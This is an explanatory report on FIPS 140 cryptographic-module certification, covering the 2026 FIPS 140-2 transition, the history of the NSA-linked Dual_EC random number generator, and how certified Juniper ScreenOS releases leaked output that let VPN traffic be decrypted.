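Under a policy the programme adopted in 2017, a new certificate is normally active for five years, after which NIST moves the module to the historical list. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *EAC Decision on Request for Interpretation 2026-01* (2026) explains "historical" as meaning that the module's documents may no longer correctly describe how to use it in approved mode. Agencies may still use a historical module, but only in existing systems. If NIST revokes a certificate, agencies must stop using the module.

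A module can become historical in less than five years if NIST retires one of its algorithms. For example, NIST set 1 July 2022 as the date for moving modules to historical status if, in approved mode, they still used certain older methods of agreeing on keys. Vendors may not have to change the module to fix this. When NIST retired some methods of encrypting one key with another at the end of 2017, vendors could revise an affected module's security policy and certificate instead.

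So a module's active or historical status doesn't show whether it has known flaws. The five-year term forces vendors to return for another review if they want to keep selling to agencies. But changing a validated module takes time and money, which affects how quickly vendors repair flaws.

### The September 2026 transition

NIST began accepting FIPS 140-3 modules in September 2020 and stopped accepting FIPS 140-2 submissions for new certificates in April 2022. It set 21 September 2026 as the last day any FIPS 140-2 certificate could be active, even one less than five years old.

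The move appears to have happened on schedule, though the evidence is indirect. NIST's overview of the programme, last updated in April 2026, still describes the move as a future event. Ivezic published an article on 21 September, the scheduled date, and still gave that date after updating the article two days later. In December, Hurst considered only FIPS 140-3 modules when looking for cryptography that regulated organisations could use in production.

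Vendors can't renew the old certificates. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, the programme won't re-evaluate a historical FIPS 140-2 module, so a manufacturer may have to build a different module into its product. Switching modules is expensive, and the commission agreed to consider historical modules case by case in voting systems submitted before January 2027.

Cloud providers have a similar problem. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, lets a provider switch to an approved FIPS 140-3 module, keep the historical module until its planned replacement is approved, or switch to the replacement before it has a certificate. The provider should record either of the last two choices as an open vulnerability, so an old module with an expired validation and a newer one with no certificate yet get the same entry, regardless of which is safer.

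### How many modules, and how long is the wait?

FedRAMP reported 614 FIPS 140-3 modules with full certification in July 2026, while Hurst's collection had 854 certificate records in December. Hurst's count may overstate the number of modules in current use. Some certificates issued from June 2024 onwards were interim certificates valid for only two years, so the earliest would have begun to expire in mid-2026. One module can also have several records. Amazon's AWS-LC 4 library has two, and OpenSSL lets vendors obtain certificates in their own names for its unchanged code. The number of active certificates is probably between the two counts.

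NIST was issuing certificates quickly by then. WinMagic announced certificate 5214 in May, and certificate 5601 followed in November, a difference of nearly 390.

Modules certified in mid-2026 had waited a long time. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon security chip shows at least 377 days in the government's queue. The chip waited 329 days for the review to begin, and the review and exchange of comments took the other 48. An Intel module in the sec-certs records waited at least 250 days and then needed another 91.

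The wait seems to have shortened since then. FedRAMP counted 285 modules in review in July, and NIST counted 181 on 30 November. Thirteen of the 181 were still waiting for a reviewer, nine of them for less than five weeks. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting since 2025, but an unpaid fee can also hold up a module at this stage.

NIST's reviewers cause only part of the delay. About 50 of the 172 modules on the November list were waiting for their laboratories to answer comments, and one series of Cisco routers had been waiting since January. These figures also exclude the laboratory's earlier work. FedRAMP counted another 234 modules at that stage in July.

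The delays affect which algorithms agencies can use. Only 23 of the 854 records in Hurst's collection covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two new algorithms designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Eight software certificates covered ML-DSA, which is used for digital signatures, and NIST had issued six of them in November.

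## How did the Dual_EC random number generator win and lose approval?

In June 2006 NIST approved four random number generators in its standard SP 800-90. One of them, Dual_EC, had a weakness that let anyone who knew a particular secret number predict its output. It remained approved until 2015, nearly eight years after two Microsoft researchers publicly described the weakness.

### A generator with two constants

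A random number generator calculates an output from its secret state and replaces that state with a new one. Dual_EC does both with the same kind of one-way calculation, using the public constant Q for the output and the public constant P for the new state.

In the real generator, P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, which is a set of number pairs (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. Mathematicians have a rule for adding two such points to get a third. Adding Q to itself s times gives sQ. Calculating sQ from s is quick, but nobody has published a practical way to find s from sQ on a large curve. From state s, Dual_EC outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ and uses the x-coordinate of sP as its next state.

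A toy version with powers of ordinary numbers works in the same way. After each calculation, divide by 23 and keep only the remainder, written "mod 23". Let Q = 5 and P = 10, and start from state 7:

- output: 5^7 mod 23 = 17
- next state: 10^7 mod 23 = 14
- next output: 5^14 mod 23 = 13

An eavesdropper who sees 17 shouldn't be able to predict 13. But suppose the person who chose the constants knows that 5^3 mod 23 = 10. The exponent 3 is the secret number, d, that links Q to P. Raising an output to the power d gives the next state, because the order of the exponents doesn't matter:

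(5^7)^3 = (5^3)^7 = 10^7 (mod 23)

The insider calculates 17^3 mod 23 = 14, which is the generator's new state, and then 5^14 mod 23 = 13, which is its next output. The insider can do this without learning the original state, 7. The same steps work for every later number. For example, 13^3 mod 23 gives the state 12, and 5^12 mod 23 gives the output 18.

With numbers this small, an outsider can find d by trying 1, 2 and 3, but the real curve has far too many possibilities to try. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) write that, as far as anyone publicly knows, Dual_EC is secure against an attacker who has P and Q but not d. Finding d from the two points would mean breaking elliptic-curve cryptography in general.

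The designer of the constants can get d much more easily by choosing a secret number first. In the toy version, a designer who starts with P = 10 can pick 15, publish Q = 10^15 mod 23 = 5, and use a short calculation to turn 15 into d = 3. Anyone else sees only 10 and 5, and can't tell whether the designer chose Q this way. A designer who wants to be trusted can instead derive Q from published text by a fixed recipe, so that nobody learns d.

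### Recovering the state in practice

On the smallest of the standard's three curves, the real generator drops the top 16 bits of each x-coordinate and outputs the remaining 30 bytes. This leaves the attacker only 65,536 possible values of the missing bits to try. About half of them correspond to a point on the curve, and multiplying each of those points by d gives roughly 32,000 candidate states. The attacker then checks which candidate predicts the next few bytes.

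Shumow and Ferguson tested this in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng* by replacing Q with a point whose secret number they knew. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

Attackers often see that much. When a browser connects to a website over TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, each side sends the other random numbers unencrypted. Either side may then use the same generator to make the secret from which both derive their encryption key. An attacker who has d can record the connection, work out the generator's state from the unencrypted numbers and calculate the key, even years later.

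### How Dual_EC entered the standards

The documents that introduced Dual_EC didn't name its designer. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs the generator's history from public records, internal NIST e-mails that the agency later released, and documents that the journalist Jeff Larson obtained. John Kelsey, one of the two NIST employees who wrote SP 800-90, eventually confirmed that the NSA had supplied the generator.

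Three standards bodies adopted Dual_EC. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) was drafting a standard for random numbers, and NIST developed SP 800-90 alongside it with essentially the same text. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already had its own draft, which did not include Dual_EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries approved that draft in 2003. The United States objected to the whole document and submitted a 153-page replacement based on the ANSI draft. The replacement contained Dual_EC with the same P and Q that NIST later published, and ISO included the generator in its 2005 standard.

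Engineers had little reason to want Dual_EC. It was up to a thousand times slower than the alternatives, according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (Green, 2013). A designer might accept a slower generator if it came with a mathematical proof that breaking it is as hard as solving a well-studied problem. At a NIST workshop in July 2004, Don Johnson of Entrust justified the slowness by claiming "increased assurance", but NIST published no such proof. Kelsey relied on others to judge the mathematics. In an internal draft, he described Dual_EC as suitable for very conservative designs, then added a note that he was "really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks.

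In October 2004 Kelsey asked Johnson where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for "some random private key", which is the number an attacker would need. He added that Q could have been generated in a way that left no such key, but the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

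Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom described the attack in a patent application in January 2005, before NIST published the standard. They proposed using it to give "trusted law enforcement agents" access to encrypted data, and described how to choose points that would prevent the attack. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to the ANSI group the same year. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to be eligible for FIPS validation. It also thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own points.

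Outside cryptographers found a second problem in the spring of 2006. Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the outputs were measurably biased, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko soon improved on his attack. Green puts an attacker's chance of predicting the next bits at around 0.1%, which is far too high for a cryptographic generator. The bias arose because Dual_EC outputs almost the whole x-coordinate. Dropping many more bits would have removed the bias and left an attacker, even one who knew d, with too many candidate points to try. NIST published the standard that June without making the change.

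### Validation required the suspect points

NIST responded to the concern about P and Q by adding an appendix that explained how users could generate their own points. It has since said that this initially mitigated the weakness.

The appendix did not help vendors that wanted a FIPS 140 certificate. Bernstein and colleagues found that it advised against generating new points, and that another paragraph required any product that needed certification to use the published ones. The requirement was already in the ANSI draft of June 2004, and NIST left it unchanged when adding the appendix. The algorithm tests also used only the published points, so a vendor that generated a safe Q would get different outputs from the same starting state and fail the known-answer test.

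The certification rules overlooked a weakness in Dual_EC and also ruled out the simplest repair, which was to use different points. A vendor could choose one of the other three generators in SP 800-90, but to get Dual_EC validated it had to use the points the NSA had supplied.

NIST revised the standard in March 2007. In the 2006 version, a product could mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request for random numbers. If it did, an attacker who saw only one block of output per request could not use d to calculate the next state from that block. The revision made the generator update its state once more at the end of every request. The attacker could then use d to calculate the updated state and only had to guess the extra data, if the product used any.

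The official reason for the revision was to stop anyone who stole the generator's current state from recovering the number it had just produced. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler design, which mixes in the extra data immediately after each output, would have done this without helping an attacker who knew d. Their argument shows that the revision was a poor choice for security, but it doesn't establish who proposed it or why.

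### The warning of 2007

Dan Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack in a short talk at the Crypto conference in August 2007. They said they weren't accusing NIST of putting in a back door and didn't know whether the designer had the secret number. They suggested dropping about half the bits of each x-coordinate and generating a new random Q for every copy of the generator.

The idea was already public, though hardly anyone had noticed. The World Intellectual Property Organization had published Certicom's patent application in July 2006, a month after NIST issued the standard. Brown later said that he had tried to make the possibility known "at first quietly", through the patent and a comment in a research paper.

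The security writer Bruce Schneier brought the talk to a wider audience that November with *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*. He advised readers not to use Dual_EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it was not withdrawing the generator because it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers.

NIST was unlikely ever to obtain the evidence it was waiting for, because whoever chose Q could have kept d on a sheet of paper, and using d leaves no trace in the product. NIST could have removed the doubt by publishing a new Q with a documented origin, and could still have kept the old Q as a non-recommended option for existing devices.

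### Which products used it

By the end of 2007, most cryptographers thought Dual_EC was dead. Six years later, Bernstein and colleagues found it in dozens of commercial libraries on NIST's list of validated generators. An informal count after newspapers revived the subject in September 2013 came to about 65 Dual_EC entries, some possibly duplicates.

Fewer products actually ran Dual_EC. NIST noted that most modules on the list contained more than one generator and might use another by default. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, asked the vendors on the list about their use of Dual_EC. Its *Dual_EC_DRBG output using untrusted curve constants may be predictable* (2013) names nine vendors, including Microsoft and BlackBerry, whose products contained Dual_EC but didn't use it by default. The nine also include Juniper, for its ScreenOS firewalls, in which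 it had replaced the standard Q with its own. Cisco said it licensed components that included the generator but never used it.

The exception was RSA, a security company whose BSAFE library other vendors built into their products. RSA told CERT/CC that the supported versions of BSAFE used Dual_EC by default, although most let customers choose another generator. According to Niederhagen's slides on the case, *Dual EC*, RSA made Dual_EC the default in 2004, two years before NIST published its standard.

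McAfee, which used BSAFE, had three affected products. One of them, a control centre for firewalls, used Dual_EC only in FIPS mode, the mode that the certificate covered. Only customers who followed the rules and switched on that mode got the suspect generator.

How quickly an attacker with d could break a connection depended on small details of each library. Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and seven other researchers measured this in 2014 by putting points of their own into four TLS libraries and attacking them with a small cluster of 16 processors:

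| Library | Longest time to recover the state |
|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | 63 minutes with several connections, about 3 hours with one |
| OpenSSL, after repair | About 1 second if the attacker knows the extra data, 83 minutes or more otherwise |

The C version of BSAFE was very weak because it sent 60 consecutive bytes of generator output unencrypted, so an attacker had to guess only the 16 bits the generator had dropped. The Java version sent 28 consecutive bytes, so the attacker had to guess 32 bits. With 1,000 processors, most of the attacks would take less than a minute.

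### OpenSSL's validated code that could not run

OpenSSL's FIPS module was the version of its library that vendors used when they needed a certificate. A sponsor paid for it to implement everything in SP 800-90A (NIST's new name for the relevant part of the standard), including Dual_EC. Steve Marquess, who managed the project, knew that Dual_EC had a dubious reputation. But it was in an official standard, and because a validation took about a year on average, the project had an incentive to fit as many features as possible into each one.

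In December 2013 OpenSSL published Marquess's account of what happened. The project had found the standard unclear about the choice of points and asked its accredited laboratory whether OpenSSL could choose its own. The laboratory replied that validation required the standard's points. This confirms that the restriction Bernstein and colleagues found in the standard also applied in practice.

OpenSSL's module passed and received certificate 1747. Its code later passed NIST's algorithm tests several hundred times as the project and other vendors validated it on more platforms. Stephen Checkoway and Matthew Green, then both at Johns Hopkins University, later discovered that Dual_EC in this module didn't work at all when a normal application called it.

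The fault was in the code for the continuous test, which requires the module to set aside its first block of output. OpenSSL set the block aside but did not move Dual_EC to its next state. When a request included extra data, which OpenSSL supplied automatically, the next block came from the old state and repeated the first one. The continuous test then reported that the generator was stuck, and the module stopped.

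The laboratory's tests couldn't reveal this because they ran the module in a special test mode. In normal operation the module throws away its first block, so its output wouldn't have matched NIST's expected answers. Test mode skipped the discarding step, which contained the bug. The tests correctly confirmed the mathematics, but nobody had tested the module by generating random numbers the way a customer's program would.

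Adding one line would have fixed the bug. OpenSSL left it in, partly because any change to validated code required new testing and review. Instead, it began the process of removing Dual_EC. Edge (2014), in *A new Dual EC DRBG flaw*, wondered whether a developer had sabotaged the generator to protect users, but conceded that this might be far-fetched. He offered no evidence of sabotage, and a forgotten state update is an ordinary programming mistake.

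The bug was also good evidence that almost nobody had used Dual_EC from OpenSSL, because anyone who tried would have seen it fail. Other companies had validated the same code under their own names, and Green found that most vendors on NIST's list had certified Dual_EC simply because they used OpenSSL's module. Unless those vendors had quietly fixed the code, many of the roughly 65 entries were for a generator that was suspect and did not work.

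### Leaked documents and withdrawal

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered a weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers discovered in 2007 in a 2006 NIST standard. It also reported that the agency had privately called its effort to get the standard adopted internationally "a challenge in finesse". Dual_EC is the only known case that fits this description.

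Within days, on 10 September, NIST reopened the standard for public comment and recommended that nobody use Dual_EC until it had resolved the concerns. Several respondents asked NIST to remove the generator. NIST acknowledged that new points might solve the problem, but concluded that the public had lost confidence in Dual_EC and dropped it from a new draft in April 2014. It urged vendors to switch to another generator without waiting for the final version. It also told federal agencies to ask their vendors whether their products relied on Dual_EC, because the list of validated generators didn't show which one a product used by default.

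The final revision, published in June 2015, dropped Dual_EC and kept the other three generators. NIST had already ruled out a transition period for Dual_EC. NIST's *Validation Notes* explain that the agency now crosses out formerly approved capabilities, such as Dual_EC, on its list.

The episode also led to two reviews of how NIST writes cryptographic standards. In February 2014, NIST published a draft description of its process and asked its main advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, for an outside assessment. That July, the committee recommended that NIST be able to assess the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. Kelsey's notes from 2004 show why this mattered, since NIST had published a generator whose security its own author didn't feel able to judge.

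In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default in BSAFE. RSA denied that it had entered into a secret contract to put a generator it knew to be flawed into its products. That denial concerns what RSA knew and intended, so it doesn't contradict the company's own statement that Dual_EC was the default or rule out that the NSA knew more than RSA did.

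### Was the weakness deliberate?

Some number d connects the published points P and Q, and anyone who has it can predict the generator's output. Nobody disputes this mathematics, but people disagree about whether the NSA kept d and meant to use it.

Richard George, who was technical director of the NSA's defensive branch from 2003 to 2011, gave an innocent explanation in a talk in May 2014. He said the NSA wanted to use Dual_EC itself and needed it in the standard. He had assumed that nobody else would choose something so slow and ugly, and he had told the standards writers that others could use any points they liked. He also said he had challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in real life, and that no one had. That last claim was already out of date, because the ten researchers who attacked the four TLS libraries had posted their results in April.

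The rest of George's account fits some of the record, since the NSA did tell the ANSI group that other users might reasonably generate their own points. But his account is also compatible with a back door. If the NSA held d, it had little to fear from using Dual_EC itself, because only the holder of d could exploit the weakness. His account also does not explain why the NSA stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to generate Q. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on that instruction, on the rule that tied validation to the NSA's points or on the reported payment to RSA.

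They also point to a proposal called Extended Random, which an NSA employee co-wrote in 2008. It would have made TLS connections send more random data unencrypted. The stated reason was that both sides needed longer random values for "cryptographic parity", a term the proposal didn't define. For an attacker with d, the change would have cut the work per connection from about 2^31 steps to 2^15. BSAFE included Extended Random as an option, but in a 2012 survey of TLS traffic, clients requested it in only about one connection in 77,000. The feature has an obvious use only for somebody who can exploit Dual_EC, though that doesn't prove bad intent.

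In 2007, however, Schneier thought Dual_EC made no sense as a trapdoor because it was public, rather obvious, and too slow for anyone to use willingly. Later events weakened this argument. NIST kept approving the generator after the warning, and RSA's customers used it by default.

The public evidence supports a deliberate back door much better than an accident, mainly because the NSA suppressed the safer method of generating Q and the leaked memos reportedly describe the weakness as intentional. But this isn't proof. The *Times* wrote only that the memos "appear to confirm" that the weakness was deliberate, CERT/CC knew of no attack on a product that used the standard's points, and nobody has published d. Bernstein and his colleagues, who collect their research on the Project Bullrun website, don't try to settle there whether the designers created Dual_EC with a back door. The NSA could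 have generated Q from a random number and then destroyed that number, but it has given outsiders no way to check whether it did.

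## How was ScreenOS certified while its VPN traffic could be decrypted?

ScreenOS is the operating system of Juniper's NetScreen firewalls and VPN gateways. Version 6.2, released in October 2008, contained Dual_EC and a programming error that sent the generator's raw output across the network. Anyone who knew the secret number linking P to Juniper's Q could therefore decrypt much of its VPN traffic. Releases with this weakness received both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certificates. In 2012 intruders replaced Q with a point of their own, but only in later releases that those certificates didn't cover.

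Most of what the public knows about the code comes from Checkoway and colleagues, who had no access to Juniper's source code. They decompiled dozens of ScreenOS releases, translating the machine code back into something a programmer can read, and compared them.

### The counter error

Version 6.1 used the X9.31 generator, which NIST approved at the time. X9.31 needs an 8-byte seed and a 24-byte cipher key, and version 6.1 took new ones from the system's entropy sources about every 10,000 requests. In version 6.2, Juniper took them from Dual_EC instead, at every request.

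On paper this was safe even if somebody could predict Dual_EC. The attack needs the generator's raw output, and X9.31 would have hidden it. In simplified form, the new code worked like this:

```
reseed():
    output = 32 bytes from Dual_EC
    seed   = first 8 bytes of output
    key    = other 24 bytes of output
    index  = 32

generate():
    index = 0
    reseed()
    while index < 32:
        put 8 bytes from X9.31 into output, starting at index
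        index = index + 8
```

The loop should run four times, with `index` at 0, 8, 16 and 24, and fill `output` with 32 bytes from X9.31. But `index` is a global variable, so `generate` and `reseed` share it. `generate` sets it to 0, then `reseed` sets it to 32, and the loop never starts because it runs only while `index` is less than 32. The bytes from Dual_EC are still in `output`, which is also global, and the rest of ScreenOS uses them as its random numbers.

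In version 6.1, the counter was local to `generate`, so reseeding couldn't change it. An undocumented command in the later versions turned off the reseeding and restored X9.31, but it introduced a different weakness.

Juniper had also put X9.31's continuous test for repeated output inside the loop, so the device skipped the test along with the generator.

The mistake is easy to overlook. Several experienced researchers read the routine knowing that it probably contained a bug, but they did not find it until Willem Pinckaers pointed out the shared variable on Twitter.

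### From a nonce to the traffic

Two VPN gateways agree on keys using the Internet Key Exchange (IKE) protocol. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other a value calculated from it, and both then derive the same key. Each side also sends a nonce, a random value used for only one connection, which is normally unencrypted in the first exchange. ScreenOS used the same generator for both the nonce and the secret number. An attacker who recovers the generator's state from the nonce can therefore calculate the secret number if the device generated that number after the nonce.

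The length of the nonce matters because an attacker has to guess the missing part of the 32-byte x-coordinate. Version 6.1 sent 20-byte nonces, as most IKE devices do. If those had come from Dual_EC, the attacker would have had to guess 12 bytes, which gives 2^96 possibilities, too many to try. Version 6.2 sent 32 bytes, of which 30 came from one point and 2 from the next, so the attacker had to guess only the 2 bytes that Dual_EC drops. Checkoway and colleagues estimate that the attack is practical only with nonces of at least about 26 bytes, and they know of no cryptographic advantage in a nonce longer than 20.

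An attacker can run Dual_EC forwards but not backwards, so a single connection was vulnerable only if its nonce was generated before its secret number. Version 6.2 made this possible when it began to prepare nonces in advance to save time during connections. It kept a queue of nonces and a shorter queue of secret numbers, and it filled the nonce queue first. The order seemed safe in the code that assembles the IKE message, where the value based on the secret number comes before the nonce.

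In one VPN configuration, the nonce queue holds four values and the queue for secret numbers holds two. After start-up, the generator fills the first queue with outputs 1 to 4 and the second with outputs 5 and 6. The first connection uses output 1 as its nonce and output 5 as its secret number, so an attacker who sees output 1 can calculate output 5. The device then refills the queues with outputs 7 and 8, and the next exchange uses outputs 2 and 6. The order usually favours the attacker, but it can work against her when the device is busy and a queue runs empty.

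Some VPN settings protected traffic despite the flaw. In the older version of IKE, a strong password shared by both gateways kept the connection secure, because the attacker needed it to calculate the keys. If the password was weak, the attacker could record the connection and test guesses with no time limit. The newer version, IKEv2, doesn't use the password in this calculation, so even a strong one gave no protection.

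To test the attack on a real product, the researchers bought a Juniper SSG 550M gateway. They replaced the Q in release 6.3.0r12 with one whose secret number they knew, and installed the modified release on the gateway. They set up three VPN connections, two with IKEv1 and one with IKEv2, and recorded the traffic. They decrypted each connection using only its own packets. This shows that someone who knew the secret number for the installed Q could read the traffic, but not that anyone knew the number for Juniper's original Q.

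### What the intruders changed

Some time before August 2012, someone gained the ability to change Juniper's source code. They replaced only the x-coordinate of Q and the stored answer for Dual_EC's known-answer test. The old answer would not have matched the output with the new Q. The altered constants first appeared in releases 6.3.0r12 (August 2012) and 6.2.0r15 (September 2012). Presumably the intruders chose the new Q so that they knew its secret number.

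A second change, apparently unrelated, put a fixed password into the login code before release 6.3.0r17 of April 2013. Anyone who entered it when logging in remotely over SSH or Telnet got full administrator access. Juniper announced both discoveries on 17 December 2015, after what it called an internal code review, so the changed Q had gone unnoticed for more than three years.

In FIPS mode, a gateway accepts new firmware only if it has a valid digital signature from Juniper. This check could not have stopped the new Q, because the intruders had altered the source code from which Juniper built its official, signed releases.

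Checkoway and colleagues consider the 2008 changes more consequential than the intrusion. The intruders needed to replace only a few constants because ScreenOS already leaked the output they needed. Without that leak, they would probably have had to make larger changes, with a greater risk of discovery.

### Which versions held certificates

Juniper validated its gateways as whole devices. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 1171* (2009), a copy of NIST's entry, lists the SSG 140 with release 6.2.0r3 at Level 2 overall, first validated in August 2009. NIST's *Certificate #1730* (2012) covers release 6.3r6 on the SSG 520M and 550M, also at Level 2. The researchers later bought a 550M.

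Each Common Criteria certificate covers eleven models. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Juniper Networks Security Appliances* (2010) states that ScreenOS releases 6.2.0r3 and 6.2.0r3a passed at EAL4 with five additional requirements. The partnership's 2012 report of the same title gives release 6.3.0r6 only EAL2, with one additional requirement.

| ScreenOS release | Who could decrypt VPN traffic | FIPS 140-2 | Common Criteria |
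|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2.0r3 and r3a | Anyone who knew the number behind Juniper's Q | Level 2 | EAL4 with additions, March 2010 |
| 6.3.0r6 | The same | Level 2, June 2012 | EAL2 with one addition, June 2012 |
| 6.3.0r12, 6.2.0r15 and later, until the repair | Anyone who knew the number behind the intruders' Q | Not on these certificates | Not on these certificates |

Customers who stayed on the certified 6.3.0r6 therefore avoided the intruders' Q, while those who installed Juniper's updates received it. Adding a newer release to a FIPS certificate could be quick. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 1168*, for two larger NetScreen models, records a switch to release 6.2.0r3 in January 2010 and, 15 days later, another to 6.2.0r3a. Certificate 1730 was updated in December 2013, over a year after the altered releases came out, but it still lists 6.3r6.

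All these certificates have since lapsed for reasons unrelated to the incident. sec-certs lists both Common Criteria certificates as ending on 1 November 2014, a year before Juniper's announcement. NIST lists certificate 1730 as historical because NIST changed its rules on random number generators, and the entry does not mention the intrusion.

The public FIPS documents name X9.31 as the random number generator and omit Dual_EC. In the security policy for release 6.3.0r6, Juniper Networks (2012) listed X9.31 as the source of IKE encryption keys and of the secret numbers used to agree on them. It said X9.31's seed came from "entropy gathered from a variety of internal sources", which fits version 6.1 better than 6.2 and later releases, in which Dual_EC supplied the seed. A buyer who read the policy carefully would therefore have had no reason to ask about Dual_EC's parameter Q.

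### Why the FIPS laboratory's tests passed

Juniper's X9.31 code apparently passed NIST's known-answer test, and the product received a validation number for it. But passing the test didn't show that a VPN connection ever used that code. OpenSSL's broken Dual_EC had passed for a similar reason.

The gateway's self-tests had the same gap. At start-up it ran a known-answer test on X9.31 and some statistical tests, which count, for example, ones, zeros and long runs of the same bit. Dual_EC's output should also pass those statistical tests, because its bias is far too small to show up in a short sample.

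Dual_EC received less scrutiny because it officially only seeded X9.31, and NIST's detailed standard for entropy sources was not yet mandatory. Juniper could not have had Dual_EC validated with its own Q anyway.

The laboratory had another chance to find the error, because FIPS testers also compare a module's documents with its source code. Checkoway and colleagues fault the laboratory for not noticing that X9.31 never ran, and they want NIST to require more thorough audits of random number code. That criticism is fair, but by their own account experts took a long time to see the shared counter, so more reading might not have been enough. Checkoway and colleagues also recommend tools that trace where each random number comes from, or that record which lines of a program run. Recording which lines ran during one VPN connection would have shown that the X9.31 loop never did.

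### What the Common Criteria laboratory examined

The Common Criteria evaluators relied on the FIPS result for cryptography. In the 2010 report, the whole section on cryptographic support is one sentence stating that the devices are FIPS 140-2 validated. The report also includes an instruction for customers to run the gateways in FIPS mode. The published reports give no sign that the Common Criteria laboratory checked the random numbers, though a buyer who saw two certificates might have assumed that both laboratories had.

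The 2010 evaluation was otherwise fairly demanding. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) began it in December 2007, ten months before version 6.2 came out, and finished in March 2010. The evaluation included a search for weaknesses at AVA_VAN.3, a level that lets evaluators use a sample of the source code. One of the additional requirements was "minimally complex internals". ScreenOS passed even though the routine that supplied its keys used a loop counter that a second function could overwrite.

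SAIC's evaluators ran 374 test cases on five models at Juniper's site. They also devised their own tests. The report lists nine topics for these, all concerning administrators, such as their roles, passwords and failed logins. For the penetration tests, the evaluators looked up known vulnerabilities and found five in earlier ScreenOS versions. Two didn't apply to the certified configuration, and Juniper had fixed the other three. The evaluators also searched the design evidence for new weaknesses and concluded that none was exploitable.

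The threats in the security target included "unintentional or intentional errors" in implementing the design, which an attacker might exploit. The vendor only has to match a listed threat with objectives and requirements, which the laboratory then tests. The listing was not a promise that someone had looked for planted code, though a buyer could easily read it that way. SAIC's laboratory had also prepared the security target (Juniper Networks, 2010, title page), so the same company helped define the claims and judged the product against them.

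The 2012 evaluation was even less likely to find the error. EAL2 doesn't require the vendor to provide source code, and the protection profile was for firewalls that filter traffic. The profile assumed that the threat of attackers looking for exploitable weaknesses was "low". That assumption poorly suited a gateway guarding government networks. Within about two months of the certificate, Juniper was shipping the intruders' Q.

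### What certification could have caught

The counter error was in the product throughout both evaluations, and a laboratory could have found it without knowing any secret by checking which generator produced the nonces. The laboratory could also have noticed that Juniper's documents didn't mention Dual_EC and asked how the company had chosen Q. If the answer left any doubt, the laboratory could have asked for a new Q derived from a published text.

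The intruders changed Q after the certified releases, so the laboratories had no chance to see the change. Testing the output would not have revealed it either. In the toy version of Dual_EC, dividing the powers of 5 by 23 leaves every remainder from 1 to 22, and the powers of 10 leave the same remainders in a different order. Someone who doesn't know the state sees the same range of numbers from either constant. The real curve behaves the same way, so the outputs from Juniper's Q and the intruders' Q look alike. Other failures have been visible in the output, which is how researchers discovered a faulty generator in the Debian operating system.

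Comparing the code of release 6.3.0r12 with that of an earlier release would have shown a new value for a constant that had no reason to change. Neither Common Criteria nor FIPS 140 required a laboratory to make this comparison when the vendor shipped an update without seeking a new certificate. The hard-coded password was also visible in the code, but a tester trying ordinary passwords would have been very unlikely to guess it.

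The two failures are nevertheless connected. If a laboratory had caught the counter error in 2009 and Juniper had fixed it, X9.31 would have hidden Dual_EC's output, and replacing Q would not have helped the intruders. They could still have added the password, but weakening the encryption another way would have required changing more of the code.

### Juniper's explanations

After NIST advised against Dual_EC in September 2013, Juniper published an article to reassure its customers. Juniper argued that ScreenOS should be safe because it used points the company had generated itself and passed Dual_EC's output through X9.31.

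Both reasons were wrong in practice. X9.31 wasn't running, and the intruders had by then replaced the Q in current releases with their own. Even the original Q would have been safe only if nobody knew its secret number, and Juniper offered no evidence of that. The article suggests that whoever wrote it didn't know about the counter error or the intrusion.

Juniper's first repair, in December 2015, restored its old Q. This shut out the intruders but left Dual_EC and the counter error in place, so anyone who knew the number behind the old Q could have resumed reading traffic. The company did not promise to remove Dual_EC until the press had covered the researchers' results.

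Juniper also declined to explain how it had chosen Dual_EC or generated Q, and Checkoway and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it had given no further details despite public questions to its chief security officer and a congressional hearing. In 2020 Senator Ron Wyden and other members of Congress wrote to ask Juniper what its investigation had found. In October of that year, Reuters reported that Juniper had told the lawmakers an unnamed national government was behind the change to Dual_EC.

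Jordan Robertson of Bloomberg News gave a fuller account in September 2021, based largely on unnamed sources. Former Juniper employees and a former US intelligence official told him that the Defense Department, a major customer, had insisted on Dual_EC. He also reported, citing people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, that APT5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, was behind the 2012 change. These claims are plausible, but outsiders can't check them against Juniper's records. A Defense Department request would explain why ScreenOS contained a slow generator it didn't need, but not where Juniper's Q came from or why X9.31 never ran.

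The timing raises suspicion because one release introduced Dual_EC, reseeding at every request, the shared counter and the longer nonces, and Checkoway and colleagues found that the attack they describe needs all four. The same release added the queue of nonces, which makes single connections easier to attack. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made these changes.

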